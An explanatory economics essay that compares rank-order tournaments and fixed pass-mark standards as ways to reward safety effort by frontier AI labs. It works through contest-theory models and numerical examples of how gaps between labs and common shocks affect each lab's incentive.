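# Rank-order tournaments and fixed thresholds as incentives for safety effort at frontier AI labs

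## Safety effort at frontier labs and two ways to reward it

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what any existing model can do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of these labs at roughly five. Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) reports that six US companies signed the voluntary safety commitments the White House published in September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Without Nvidia, which is mainly a chip maker, that list also comes to five. China also has several strong developers.

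Frontier AI labs compete to build more capable models, and they also spend money on making those models less dangerous. How much they spend depends partly on how they are rewarded for it. Governments, customers and outside raters can reward only the lab that ranks first on safety, or every lab that meets a fixed standard. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1980s, mostly for workers inside a firm. For AI, the practical question is whether rewarding only the leader makes labs that are far behind stop trying, and whether a fixed standard avoids this.

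### What counts as safety effort

Safety effort is the money, staff and computing power a lab uses, and the delay it accepts, to lower the risk from its models. TaxProf Blog's summary of a proposal for tax relief on such work lists alignment research (getting a system to behave as its makers intend), testing against malicious attacks, interpretability (tools that make a model's decisions understandable) and training staff in secure design. Some of the work needs more than one lab. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes labs testing each other's models, sharing reports of incidents and near-misses, and agreeing to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold.

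Safety effort can include computing power and delay, which are easy to overlook because neither looks like a safety budget. According to *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), OpenAI publicly promised its safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured, but later left the team with only 1% to 2%. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the first and longest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the time would go mainly into improving alignment and the security of the model's weights, in an announcement reposted on the forum LessWrong (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

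Safety effort is hard to separate from commercial work. For example, training that stops a chatbot from giving toxic answers also makes the chatbot easier to sell. Arbel calls this problem the most serious objection to subsidising safety research, but answers that labs already have enough reason to invest in capability, so they would gain little by diverting a modest subsidy to it. This answer does not address relabelling, where a lab claims a reward for work it would have done anyway.

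### Why a lab may spend too little

A lab pays for its own safety effort, but much of the benefit goes to other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as an ordinary market failure. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers harm that never appears in the developer's accounts. Developers have even less incentive to prevent harm that is spread across many people, arrives late or is hard to trace.

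The mismatch is larger for catastrophic harm. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so any damage beyond that falls on others. Insurance might not cover the gap either. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic's share-sale prospectus warned investors that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A firm can be rich enough to pay for ordinary lawsuits and still be far too small to pay for a catastrophe. This is consistent with *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), which reports little evidence that the major AI developers are "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to pay the damages a court would award. The same article adds that liability is also weaker where many AI systems interact, because it may be impossible to prove which developer caused the harm.

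Rivals and customers take a share of the benefit too. A lab that publishes a new safety technique has paid to develop it, but its competitors can use it for free. Arbel calls this the appropriability problem. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) formally models the customers' share. One company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The supplier decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies can add their own training before they compete for customers. A safer model saves the agencies money because they bear the cost when the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice. But the supplier has already spent its money when the bargaining starts, and the fee may return only part of the agencies' savings. In an invented example, if the training costs $6 million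 and saves the agencies $10 million, a supplier that recovers half of the savings loses $1 million.

Competition adds further pressure, because a lab that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses alignment researcher Paul Christiano's term "safety tax" for the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent unaligned one. Felstead, following earlier work by Amanda Askell and colleagues, describes the result as a collective action problem in which all the labs would be better off if all were careful, but each believes it gains by being less careful.

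In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) estimate that labs spend tens to hundreds of times as much on making systems powerful as on making them safe. Nobody knows what the right ratio would be, so this ratio alone does not prove that labs spend too little on safety. The argument that they do rests on who pays for safety and who benefits from it.

### Two reward rules

A rank-order tournament rewards contestants by their place in the ranking, regardless of the margins between them. For example, a school might give a prize to the best pupil in a class. A fixed standard, or threshold, rewards everyone whose measured performance reaches a level announced in advance. An exam with a pass mark is a fixed standard, and it's possible for everyone in the class to pass or for no one to.

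Suppose three pupils expect marks of 90, 87 and 50, and an evening of extra study adds about three marks. One evening could decide whether the pupil on 87 gets the prize, but even a week of evenings would not win it for the pupil on 50. Economists call the rise in expected reward from one more unit of effort the marginal incentive, and for that pupil it is close to zero. Roman Sheremeta's *The pros and cons of workplace tournaments* (IZA World of Labor) describes the usual consequence, the discouragement effect, in which a weaker contestant facing a much stronger one cuts back or drops out.

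If a pass mark of 60 replaces the prize, the pupil on 50 again has a reason to study, since four evenings would be enough. The pupils on 90 and 87 no longer have one, because they will pass anyway. A fourth pupil, on 15, may find the pass mark as hopeless as the prize. A fixed standard therefore also leaves some pupils without a reason to study, and which pupils these are depends on where the examiner sets the pass mark.

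Nobody outside a lab observes its safety effort directly. Raters observe a score, which also reflects luck and measurement error. Individual noise affects only one contestant's score, as when a pupil has a headache on the day of an exam. A common shock moves everyone's score together. An unusually hard exam, for example, may cause half the class to fail but leaves the ranking unchanged. For AI labs, a newly discovered attack that gets past every company's safeguards would be a common shock.

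Another advantage of ranking, as Sheremeta points out, is that it can be easier to tell which of two workers did better than to measure exactly what each produced. This matters for AI because the science of safety is young. A panel of experts may agree that one lab is more careful than another without being able to say how much care is enough, which they would need to know to set a fixed standard. A combined rule sets a standard that all labs must meet and adds an extra reward for ranking high among those that meet it.

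### The capability race and a contest for safety

Labs already race to build more capable AI. The capability prize is the profit, power or status that a lab expects from reaching advanced AI before its rivals. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy has described a model of this race in which economists assume that firms see enormous value in being first. A safety reward is anything a lab gains by being judged safe, such as money, contracts, market access or reputation.

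A safety contest would come on top of the capability race. Amodei has made the idea part of Anthropic's strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that the company wanted "to make safety something on which AI companies compete", which he calls a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) explains that this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like pressure to spread them, rather than hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

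A gap between contestants may have different effects in the capability race and in a contest for a safety reward. If a lab whose models are well behind the best gives up on the capability prize, it has less to gain from skipping tests, which might even lower the risk. It might instead cut its safety effort to catch up. If a lab that is behind on safety gives up on the safety reward, its safety effort falls, and it can put the freed money and computing power into the capability race.

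The most capable lab is not necessarily the safest. Arbel notes that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a safety ranking may favour the most capable lab even if it takes no more care than the others. Amodei argues that the race to the top works better for the leading company, which can do more to pull others up, although it still works to some extent for the rest. If he is right, the same safety practice brings a larger return to the capability leader than to a laggard.

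According to Amodei's announcement of the training delay, US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart in capability, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Safety has no common unit like time for measuring such gaps, and a lab can be ahead on one kind of safety work and behind on another.

### Which rewards exist, and how they pay

**Reputation** is the reward that labs already receive, and it depends mostly on rank. Amodei asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. A job candidate with several offers can accept only one, so a lab has to be better than the alternatives to recruit them. Public report cards such as the AI Safety Index make labs easier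 to compare.

**Government procurement** can reward safety by threshold or by rank. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" for firms that demonstrate safety leadership, with benefits that include priority in federal purchasing. If every firm that meets the charter's terms could join, membership would be a threshold reward. But priority for a particular contract is worth most to a firm whose rivals lack it, so the reward would still depend partly on rank. The government can also use its purchasing power to oppose a lab's restrictions on how its models are used. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that the wider dispute was still in court in October.

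**Market access** usually depends on a threshold, so a product that meets the requirements may go on sale. Labs' own safety frameworks and some state laws already contain thresholds of various kinds. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal to require a government evaluation by CAISI, the federal testing body, before each frontier release. It found the requirement weaker than it looks, because CAISI could not block a release and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Access could in principle depend on rank instead. Tsoy cites a 2025 model by Jagadeesan and colleagues in which a company can enter the market only if its model is safe enough compared with others.

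**Lighter oversight** is usually a threshold reward. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, gives a flag and a listing on its website to worksites that meet the standards of its Voluntary Protection Programs. Arbel's charter would offer AI firms simpler compliance procedures and faster security clearances.

The simplest tax credit pays a lab in proportion to its spending on safety research, like a piece rate, so it is neither a tournament nor a fixed threshold. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) proposes a 25% credit for labs that spend more on AI security research than they did the year before. Each lab therefore has its own threshold, and a sharp increase in spending this year raises its threshold for next year. Arbel adds a tax credit for buyers. A business that chose a certified AI system might get 10% off its usage costs, and any developer whose system met the certification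 could benefit, including a foreign one. The certifier would update the requirements every six or twelve months, so this threshold would also move. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, in background notes to a forecasting question, found that no US bill for tax incentives tied to AI security audits had got past the proposal stage.

Prizes are the clearest case of reward by rank. Arbel suggests a presidential medal for safety research, awarded to perhaps three organisations a year and modelled on the Baldrige award for quality management, which carries no cash. Winners would also have to publish certain safety practices or tools, so the medal comes close to combining rank with a fixed threshold. The same proposal includes a public leaderboard that ranks organisations by how quickly they solve recognised safety problems.

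### What each kind of evidence can show

Economists can use contest theory and formal models of AI races to work out exactly how a reward rule changes the best choice for a contestant who wants the highest payoff. They cannot tell from the mathematics whether labs choose this way, and every model leaves something out. Tsoy's model, for example, covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce but excludes catastrophic risks.

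In controlled experiments, researchers choose the rule, control for differences in ability and measure effort directly. But they usually observe people working on a single task in one-off, anonymous encounters. Sheremeta lists both features among the limits of tournament research. Both matter here because a lab divides its resources between capability and safety, and competes year after year with rivals it knows well.

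Field evidence from other industries involves real stakes and experienced contestants, but there is less of it than laboratory evidence, according to Sheremeta, and it is harder to interpret. More able people tend to choose tournaments, so good results under a tournament may come from who entered rather than from the rule. Studies of public ratings are closer to a lab's situation because they show how whole firms react to a published score, but a score can rise because conduct improved or only because reporting did.

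AI labs' own record is the only direct evidence of how they behave under rankings and thresholds. It covers a handful of companies over a few years, during which their models, the law and public opinion all changed quickly. No comparable group of labs went without rankings and thresholds, so a change in a lab's conduct after a new grade or rule may have had another cause.

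## Theory for equal labs: a prize for first place compared with a fixed standard

Suppose that two labs are equal, so that a given amount of safety effort costs both the same and raises their expected scores by the same amount. This case can show how much effort each rule produces for the same money, how luck affects that effort, and where to set a pass mark. Because neither lab is behind, it can't show whether a gap would make the weaker lab give up.

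### A prize for first place

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, modelled two workers whose effort their employer cannot see. Two labs fit the same model. Each lab's score is its safety effort plus its own random noise, which averages zero. Effort has a cost C, and each extra unit costs more than the one before. C includes what a lab loses in the capability race, such as sales missed by delaying a release. The lab with the higher score receives W₁ and the other receives W₂, whatever the margin. Both labs choose their effort at the same time and are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoff.

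Let lab A's effort be a and lab B's effort be b. A wins if its lead in effort, a − b, is larger than B's noise minus A's noise. The density of this noise difference, g, measures how likely the difference is to land near a given value. If A adds a sliver of effort, the result changes only when A would otherwise have lost by less than that sliver. The chance of such a near miss is g(a − b) times the sliver, and turning a loss into a win is worth W₁ − W₂. So A goes on adding effort until its marginal cost, C′(a), has risen to the marginal incentive:

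C′(a) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(a − b)

B reasons in the same way. Equal labs settle on equal effort, so the lead is zero:

C′(a) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

Effort therefore depends on the spread between the prizes. Adding a million dollars to both prizes doesn't change effort, though it may make a lab more willing to enter. Noisier scores reduce effort because close results become rarer and g(0) falls. Since both labs work equally hard, luck alone decides who wins.

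The formula fails when there is too little luck. Suppose the winner gets a prize of 1, the loser gets nothing, and effort costs half its square. If each lab's noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1, the formula implies an effort of 2.8, which costs about 4. No lab would accept that cost for an even chance of winning 1. But if both labs did nothing, either could win with a little effort, so no fixed pair of efforts is stable. *Prizes and incentives* (Nalebuff and Stiglitz, 1983) shows that with no noise, contestants vary their effort at random. In the paper's example, two contestants each get a payoff of 0.44, not far below the best possible 0.50, but competition eliminates the whole gain as more contestants join.

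### A bonus for passing a fixed standard

Now suppose that a regulator pays a bonus to each lab that scores at least s. Extra effort helps only if the lab would otherwise have just missed the standard. If f is the density of one lab's own noise, the lab adds effort until

C′(a) = bonus × f(s − a)

Under a fixed standard, a lab's incentive depends on the distance between the standard and the lab's expected score, and no longer on the rival's effort or luck. If the noise follows the normal distribution (the bell curve), the bonus gives the strongest incentive when that distance is zero. The incentive falls to 61% of its maximum when the standard is one standard deviation too high or too low, and to 14% when it is two standard deviations off. A regulator who misjudges what the labs can do can therefore lose most of the incentive, a risk that a tournament organiser does not face.

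Lazear and Rosen concluded that trying to beat a standard has "the same incentive effects" as trying to beat another player. They noted that, for any standard, some spread between the higher and lower payments makes risk-neutral workers choose the efficient effort.

This equivalence assumes that the employer can widen the spread at no cost. In their solution for the tournament, the winner receives a worker's expected output plus a stake and the loser receives expected output minus that stake, so the employer funds the winner's larger prize by lowering the loser's wage. A government that offers labs a safety prize has no wage to lower, so a larger spread costs it money. It therefore matters which rule gets more effort from a given sum.

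Another advantage of tournaments, according to Lazear and Rosen, is that ranking workers can cost less than measuring their output. But they pointed out that the result of a two-worker contest depends on the rival's luck as well as the worker's own, so the noise has twice the variance it would have if the worker were judged against a standard. Workers who dislike risk might therefore prefer the standard.

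### A worked example with a pool of 1

Suppose each lab's noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the sponsor has a pool of 1 to award. If the lab with the higher score wins the pool, the marginal incentive is g(0). The difference between the two labs' noises has a standard deviation of √2, so g(0) is 0.40 ÷ √2, or about 0.28.

The sponsor could instead pay half the pool to each lab that reaches a standard equal to the expected score. The density of one lab's noise at zero is 0.40, and half of that is 0.20.

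The sponsor can also pay the whole pool to the higher scorer, but only if that lab passes the standard. This is a strict version of the combined rule, since a lab that passes but comes second gets nothing. The rival fails half the time, and then the lab only has to pass the standard, which contributes 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20. When the rival passes, the lab has to beat the rival, which contributes half of 0.28, or 0.14. The total is 0.34.

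| Rule | Marginal incentive from a pool of 1 | Expected spending | Marginal incentive per unit of expected spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place takes all | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Half to each lab that passes | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| First place takes all, if it passes | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The tournament beats the plain standard in the second column but not in the last, because the standard leaves money unspent. Each lab passes half the time, so on average the sponsor keeps half the pool. If unspent money lapses at the end of the year, the sponsor gains nothing by saving it, so the second column is the right comparison. Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024), in *Tournaments with a Standard*, make this assumption and give the example of university departments with a fixed sum for pay rises. If the sponsor can use the savings elsewhere, it can double the bonus and pay 1 to each lab that passes.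 Average spending is then 1, as in the tournament, and the marginal incentive is 0.40, but the sponsor will owe 2 in some years and nothing in others.

A sponsor that cares only about average spending can do better still with a harder standard and a larger bonus. With a standard one standard deviation above the expected score, each lab passes about 16% of the time, and the marginal incentive per unit of expected spending rises to 0.76. But to spend 1 on average, the sponsor must offer each lab a bonus of about 3.2, and it would owe 6.3 if both passed. Drugov and colleagues likewise note that the best standard is higher when the sponsor cares about what it pays out.

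The comparison also depends on the number of labs. With three equal labs, the prize for first place and the plain standard are almost equal per unit of expected spending, at 0.28 and 0.27. With five, roughly the number of frontier labs, the prize is ahead by 0.23 to 0.16. Under the standard, the same expected spending on bonuses is spread over more labs. In the tournament, adding labs raises the winning score, and with normal noise a reward for a high score draws more effort per unit paid. So the plain standard's advantage in the last column of the table holds only for two labs, at least when the standard is set at the expected score.

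Adding a standard to the tournament also has less effect when there are more labs, because at least one of five labs will nearly always pass. With five labs and a prize pool of 1, the standard raises the marginal incentive only from 0.233 to 0.234. In a different contest, where each lab's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, Drugov and colleagues' formula implies that the best standard raises effort by about 14% with two labs but by less than 1% with five.

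### When a shock hits every lab's score

Evaluators might replace an easy safety test with a much harder one, or a new generation of models might bring a kind of risk that no lab has safeguards against. Either event would lower all the labs' scores together.

In the two-lab example, a random shock common to both scores cancels when the sponsor compares the labs, so the tournament's marginal incentive stays at 0.28. Against a fixed standard, the shock adds to each lab's own noise. If the shock also has a standard deviation of 1, the combined noise has a standard deviation of √2, and the marginal incentive from a bonus of 1 per lab falls from 0.40 to 0.28. The two schemes then give equal incentives, and the tournament gives the stronger one if the shock is larger. The standard's incentive falls to 0.18 when the shock has a standard deviation of 2, and to 0.13 when it is 3. If the sponsor has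 a fixed pool and any unspent money lapses, the tournament gives the stronger incentive even without a common shock.

The combined rule loses less incentive because the shock does not affect its ranking part. With a fixed pool, its marginal incentive falls from 0.34 to 0.28 when the shock has a standard deviation of 1, matching the plain tournament, and to 0.23 when the standard deviation is 2. Per unit of expected spending, its incentive remains higher than the plain tournament's throughout.

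Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, proved more general results for contestants who dislike risk. They compared the best possible tournament with the best possible individual contract, which may pay any amount for any score. They explained that a contestant competing against a rival faces a random standard. This is useful if the standard moves with the contestant's own luck, as it does when a shock hits both contestants. Otherwise it only adds noise, so the best individual contract beats the best tournament when there is no common shock. If the common shock varies widely enough, the best tournament beats the best individual contract, which then offers no incentive. With enough contestants, the tournament does as well as a contract set by a sponsor who can see the shock.

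Their result in favour of tournaments applies better to AI labs than their result in favour of contracts. If a tournament does better than every contract based on a lab's own score when the shock is large, it also does better than a pass mark, which is one such contract. The result in favour of contracts applies less well to a pass mark, since the best contract may be much more finely graded than pass or fail. Five labs are also too few to rely on a theorem about large numbers of contestants.

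Green and Stokey also find that the best tournament does not depend on how large or how likely the common shocks are, so the organiser does not need to know either. This is useful in a young field, because a regulator who instead sets a pass mark for next year's models has to guess how hard next year's tests will be.

In Nalebuff and Stiglitz's model, the shock is a common factor that multiplies each worker's effort, and output is the result plus individual noise. Workers see the factor before they choose their effort, but the employer never sees it. Nalebuff and Stiglitz give the example of a test of unknown difficulty, where a teacher who grades by percentile can use the same scale for every class. For labs, the factor might rise when someone publishes a technique that makes each hour of safety research more productive.

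In such a contest, effort rises with the factor although the prize stays the same. With a cost of half the square of effort and a prize of 1, doubling the factor doubles effort from 0.28 to 0.56. Effort rises less with a bonus of 1 for meeting a fixed standard. If the standard equals the expected score before the change, effort rises from 0.40 to 0.59, because the labs now pass comfortably and have less reason to do more. When the task is instead hard and the quota high, Nalebuff and Stiglitz point out that a worker may decide not to try for the bonus.

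Experimental subjects have not always behaved as these models predict. Wu and Roe (2003) found that tournament effort seemed to fall as the common shock grew more variable, and that people tended to work harder under fixed standards.

A harder test makes all labs look less safe than they are, so it should not affect a ranking, and it doesn't. A new class of risk, however, actually makes labs less safe. If it makes them all dangerous, a tournament still pays the best lab in full, whereas a fixed standard pays nobody. Protecting incentives from common shocks therefore helps motivate labs, but a regulator deciding whether a model may go on sale needs to know about those shocks.

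When the reward is reputation, a rival's good result can help as well as hurt. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2026) models workers whose pay depends on how talented the market believes they are. If colleagues do well, the market may conclude that the whole group is talented, or that the task was easy. Noise that affects everyone is a reason to rate workers relative to their colleagues. But when the ratings are public and the workers' costs are similar, the best system in the model publishes everyone's full results, whatever the noise. By that reasoning, a rater of similar labs would do better to publish their scores than only a ranking or a list of passes.

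### The best standard and the best way to split the money

The combined rule's 0.34 in the two-lab example is the most that a standard can add. Suppose that a lab needs noise of at least t to pass. The marginal incentive for the top prize is

f(t) × F(t) + the integral of f² above t

where F(t) is the chance that the rival fails. The first term covers the cases where the lab has only the standard to beat, and the second covers those where it has to beat the rival. If t rises slightly, this sum changes at the rate f′(t) × F(t), where f′ is the slope of the density. The sum therefore stops rising where the density does, at the peak of the noise distribution.

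Drugov and colleagues proved this for any number of contestants and any division of the prizes. The best standard is always at a mode of performance, a score where the density peaks. If there are several peaks, the best standard is at the highest peak or at one with a higher score. They assume that the contestants are equal and risk-neutral, that their noise is independent, and that the sponsor has a fixed pool and wants as much effort as possible. The proof also requires enough noise for a stable equilibrium to exist.

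Their result lets us test an existing standard by its pass rate. If the noise is symmetric with a single peak, half the contestants should pass. A standard that everyone passes is then too low to draw the most effort, though it may be right as a minimum condition for selling a product. The standard should also rise with the prizes, because larger prizes raise everyone's expected score.

How the sponsor should divide the pool depends on the upper tail of the noise, which describes how often luck produces an exceptionally good score. In a light-tailed distribution such as the normal, the best scores lie close together, so a little more effort has a good chance of changing who comes first. The sponsor should then give the whole pool to the top scorer, provided it passes. In a heavy-tailed distribution such as the Pareto, the luckiest contestant is usually so far ahead that a little more effort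 rarely changes who comes first, and the sponsor should divide the pool equally among all who pass. The exact test is whether the chance of landing at a given score, among contestants who reach at least that score, rises with the score, which favors a single prize, or falls, which favors equal shares.

For example, suppose the noise is never negative and exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x/4)². With two labs and a pool of 1, paying only first place gives a marginal incentive of 0.20. Paying half the pool to each lab that passes gives 0.25 if the standard equals the score that the expected effort produces with zero noise. A lab that puts in that effort is certain to pass, so a lab that fails must have put in less. Both labs pass, the sponsor spends the whole pool, and the labs no longer compete with each other.

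Drugov and colleagues proved that, for the bell curve and similar light-tailed noise, no other scheme does better among those that treat contestants alike, never pay less for a higher score and stay within the pool. Knowing the exact scores therefore doesn't help a sponsor who already knows who passed and who came first. Under a class of heavy-tailed noise, equal shares are optimal in the same sense.

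### Which kind of luck safety work involves

Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, list sales of creative products and financial markets among the settings with heavy tails, and suggest that this is increasingly true of innovation and creative ideas. Safety research may be similar. Most projects might reduce risk a little while a few lead to a method that every lab adopts, and it may be hard to predict which ones will. If the sponsor rewards the risk reduction itself, this is a reason to share the money among all labs that do serious work.

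Scores on a safety test, by contrast, have an upper limit. No lab can block more than 100% of attacks, so even the best lab cannot score far above one that blocks 95%. This limit makes a light tail more plausible, which strengthens the case for a single prize for the best lab that passes. The best rule for the same labs might therefore depend on whether the sponsor rewards test results or discoveries.

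Rare disasters do not support equal sharing in this model, because they make the bottom tail of the distribution heavy, while the best way to divide the prizes depends on the top tail. A more serious problem is that neither rule accounts for the size of a failure. A lab that narrowly misses the standard and a lab that causes a catastrophe both receive nothing. Nalebuff and Stiglitz make the same complaint about contests, where a contestant who does no work loses no more than one who just misses first place.

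In the 2018 paper, which has no standard, the best tournament pays only the winner when the noise has light tails, and pays everyone but the last equally when the tails are heavy enough. A sponsor may not know which kind of noise to expect. Drugov and Ryvkin (2025), in *Robust Tournaments*, looked for the prizes that guarantee the most effort under the worst possible noise, given only a limit on how spread out it can be. These prizes give something to every rank except the last, and distinctly more to first place. With few contestants, this is still close to winner-take-all. Even so, in the worst case, paying only the winner can produce up to 35.5% less effort than these prizes with four contestants, and up to 98.9% less with ten.

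## Theory for unequal labs: when a gap makes a laggard stop trying

Labs do not start out equal. One may already have an experienced safety team and well-tested safeguards, while another still has to build both. We can model this by giving lab A a head start, so that its score is its effort plus the head start plus noise, while lab B's score is still its effort plus noise. The gap is the difference between their expected scores. Everything else is the same as in the two-lab example, including that each lab's noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, so a gap of 2 means two standard deviations of one lab's noise.

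### How a gap weakens a prize for first place

Each lab now goes on adding effort until its marginal cost equals

prize × g(gap)

The formula is the same for both labs. A little extra effort helps either lab only when it would otherwise narrowly lose, and in both cases this requires luck to favour B by about the size of the gap. Such near-ties become rarer as the gap grows, so the incentive weakens for both labs. For a prize of 1, the marginal incentive is 0.28 with no gap, 0.22 with a gap of 1, 0.10 with a gap of 2 and 0.03 with a gap of 3. Over the same gaps, B's chance of coming first falls from 50% to 24%, 8% and 2%.

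In this model, a gap reduces the leader's effort as much as the laggard's, although economists usually describe the discouragement effect as something that happens to the weaker contestant. If the cost of effort is half its square, each lab's effort equals its marginal incentive, and a gap of 2 makes both labs cut their effort by almost two-thirds. Because A will probably win anyway, extra effort by either lab is less likely to change the result. Since both labs cut back equally, the gap stays the same. If B is behind because its cost of safety effort is higher, B also does less for the same incentive, and the gap widens.

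A sponsor could make up for the gap with a larger prize, but the prize required grows quickly as the gap widens. Lazear and Rosen derived the spread between the winner's and loser's prizes that makes two unequal workers choose the efficient effort. If the noise is normally distributed, their condition implies that the spread must be 2.7 times as large at a gap of 2 as at no gap, and 9.5 times as large at a gap of 3.

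A more accurate safety test can discourage a laggard that still had a chance under the old one. Less noise increases effort when two labs are equal. But when their expected scores are 2 points apart, halving the noise in each score cuts the marginal incentive from 0.10 to 0.01, because the gap then spans twice as many standard deviations. Doubling the noise barely changes the incentive, to 0.11.

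### A fixed standard can discourage too

Under a fixed standard, a bonus of 1 gives a marginal incentive of 0.40 to a lab whose expected score equals the standard, 0.24 to a lab 1 above or below it, 0.05 at a distance of 2 and 0.004 at a distance of 3. The last figure is about one-seventh of the tournament's incentive at a gap of 3, because a laggard in a tournament can also win through the leader's bad luck, while only its own luck can help it meet a fixed standard. A standard set too far from a lab's expected score can therefore discourage the lab more than a strong rival does.

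But a sponsor can choose the standard, unlike the gap between the labs. The table compares a prize of 1 for first place with a bonus of 1 for each lab that passes.

| Gap | Prize for first place: each lab | Standard midway between the labs: each lab | Standard at the leader's expected score: laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
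| 3 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.004 |

At a gap of 2, a standard midway between the labs gives each an incentive of 0.24, more than twice what the tournament gives. It costs the same on average, because the leader passes 84% of the time and the laggard 16%, so the sponsor expects to pay one bonus. But if the sponsor has a fixed pool of 1 and can offer each lab only half, the standard's incentive also halves, to 0.12 at this gap. The tournament then gives the stronger incentive when the gap is less than about 1.7, and the midway standard does when the gap is larger.

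Whether a fixed standard keeps a laggard trying depends on where the sponsor sets it. A standard at the leader's expected score gives the laggard an incentive of 0.05, compared with 0.10 in the tournament, and lowers the sponsor's expected spending from 1 to 0.52. If the sponsor raises the bonus until it again expects to spend 1, the laggard's incentive returns to 0.10 and the leader's rises to 0.76. If the standard is 1 point higher, the laggard's incentive is only 0.03 at the same expected spending.

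Moving the standard mainly changes which lab works harder. At a gap of 2, the two labs' incentives add up to 0.48 with the standard midway between them, and to 0.45 with the standard at either lab's expected score. A regulator that worries most about the less careful lab should therefore set the standard near that lab's level, although the leader will then have little reason to improve.

The comparison changes again if several labs are close at the front. Suppose two labs are level and a third is 2 behind. A prize of 1 for first place gives each of the front two a marginal incentive of 0.29, since they have each other to beat. The third has to beat both, and its incentive is only 0.04. A standard midway between the front two and the third, with a bonus that keeps expected spending at 1, gives each lab an incentive of 0.13. The tournament produces a larger total incentive, 0.62 against 0.39,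 but almost all of it goes to the two labs already ahead.

Lazear and Rosen similarly found that when an employer pairs strong and weak workers at random, the more common type has the stronger incentive because its members more often compete against an equal. If most frontier labs are close together on safety and one is far behind, a tournament would work well for most of them but badly for the lagging lab, which probably needs the incentive most.

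### When the highest effort always wins

The gap can also come from how much each lab values the prize, or how much effort costs it. Economists often study this case with an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid and the highest bidder always wins. If the bids are effort, this is a tournament without luck. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, point out that a contestant with higher costs behaves like one that values the prize less. For example, a lab that pays twice as much as its rival for each unit of effort acts as if the prize were worth half as much to it.

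Suppose both labs value the prize at 1. As in the earlier case without noise, each chooses its effort at random, here with every level between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each lab's effort averages 0.5, so on average their combined effort equals the value of the prize and neither lab gains anything.

Now suppose that A values the prize at 1 and B values it at 0.5. B will never put in more than 0.5, so A can guarantee itself a payoff of almost 0.5 by putting in slightly more than that. A won't choose any effort that gives it less. If A puts in x, its payoff is its chance of winning minus x, so B's effort must be below x with probability 0.5 + x. B must therefore do nothing half the time, and otherwise choose an effort at random between 0 and 0.5, with every level equally likely. A always chooses at random from the same range, which leaves B with an average gain of zero whatever effort it chooses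 in that range. A's average effort is 0.25 and B's is 0.125. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, used contests with unequal values to explain why few groups compete for political favours, and why they spend so little compared with what the favours are worth.

The Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, has much more luck. Each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so a lab that does a third of the work wins a third of the time. Each lab adds effort until one more unit is worth exactly what it costs:

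value × rival's effort ÷ (total effort)² = 1

If both labs value the prize at 1, each lab's effort is 0.25. If one values it at 1 and the other at 0.5, their efforts are 2/9 and 1/9, according to the general formula in Corchón (2007), *The theory of contests*.

| Contest | Efforts when the values are 1 and 1 | Efforts when the values are 1 and 0.5 | Weaker lab's chance of winning when the values are 1 and 0.5 |
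|---|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.25 and 0.125 | 25% |
| Tullock contest | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.22 and 0.11 | 33% |

Inequality cuts total effort by 62% in the all-pay auction but by only a third in the Tullock contest. The weaker lab's effort falls by 75% in the auction and by 56% in the Tullock contest. In the auction, the lab that makes even slightly more effort wins, so equal labs work hard, but a stronger lab only has to exceed the most effort its rival would ever make. In the Tullock contest, extra effort slightly improves a lab's chance of winning whether it is ahead or behind. Labs therefore have less reason than in the auction to work hard when they are equal, but also less reason to stop when they are unequal.

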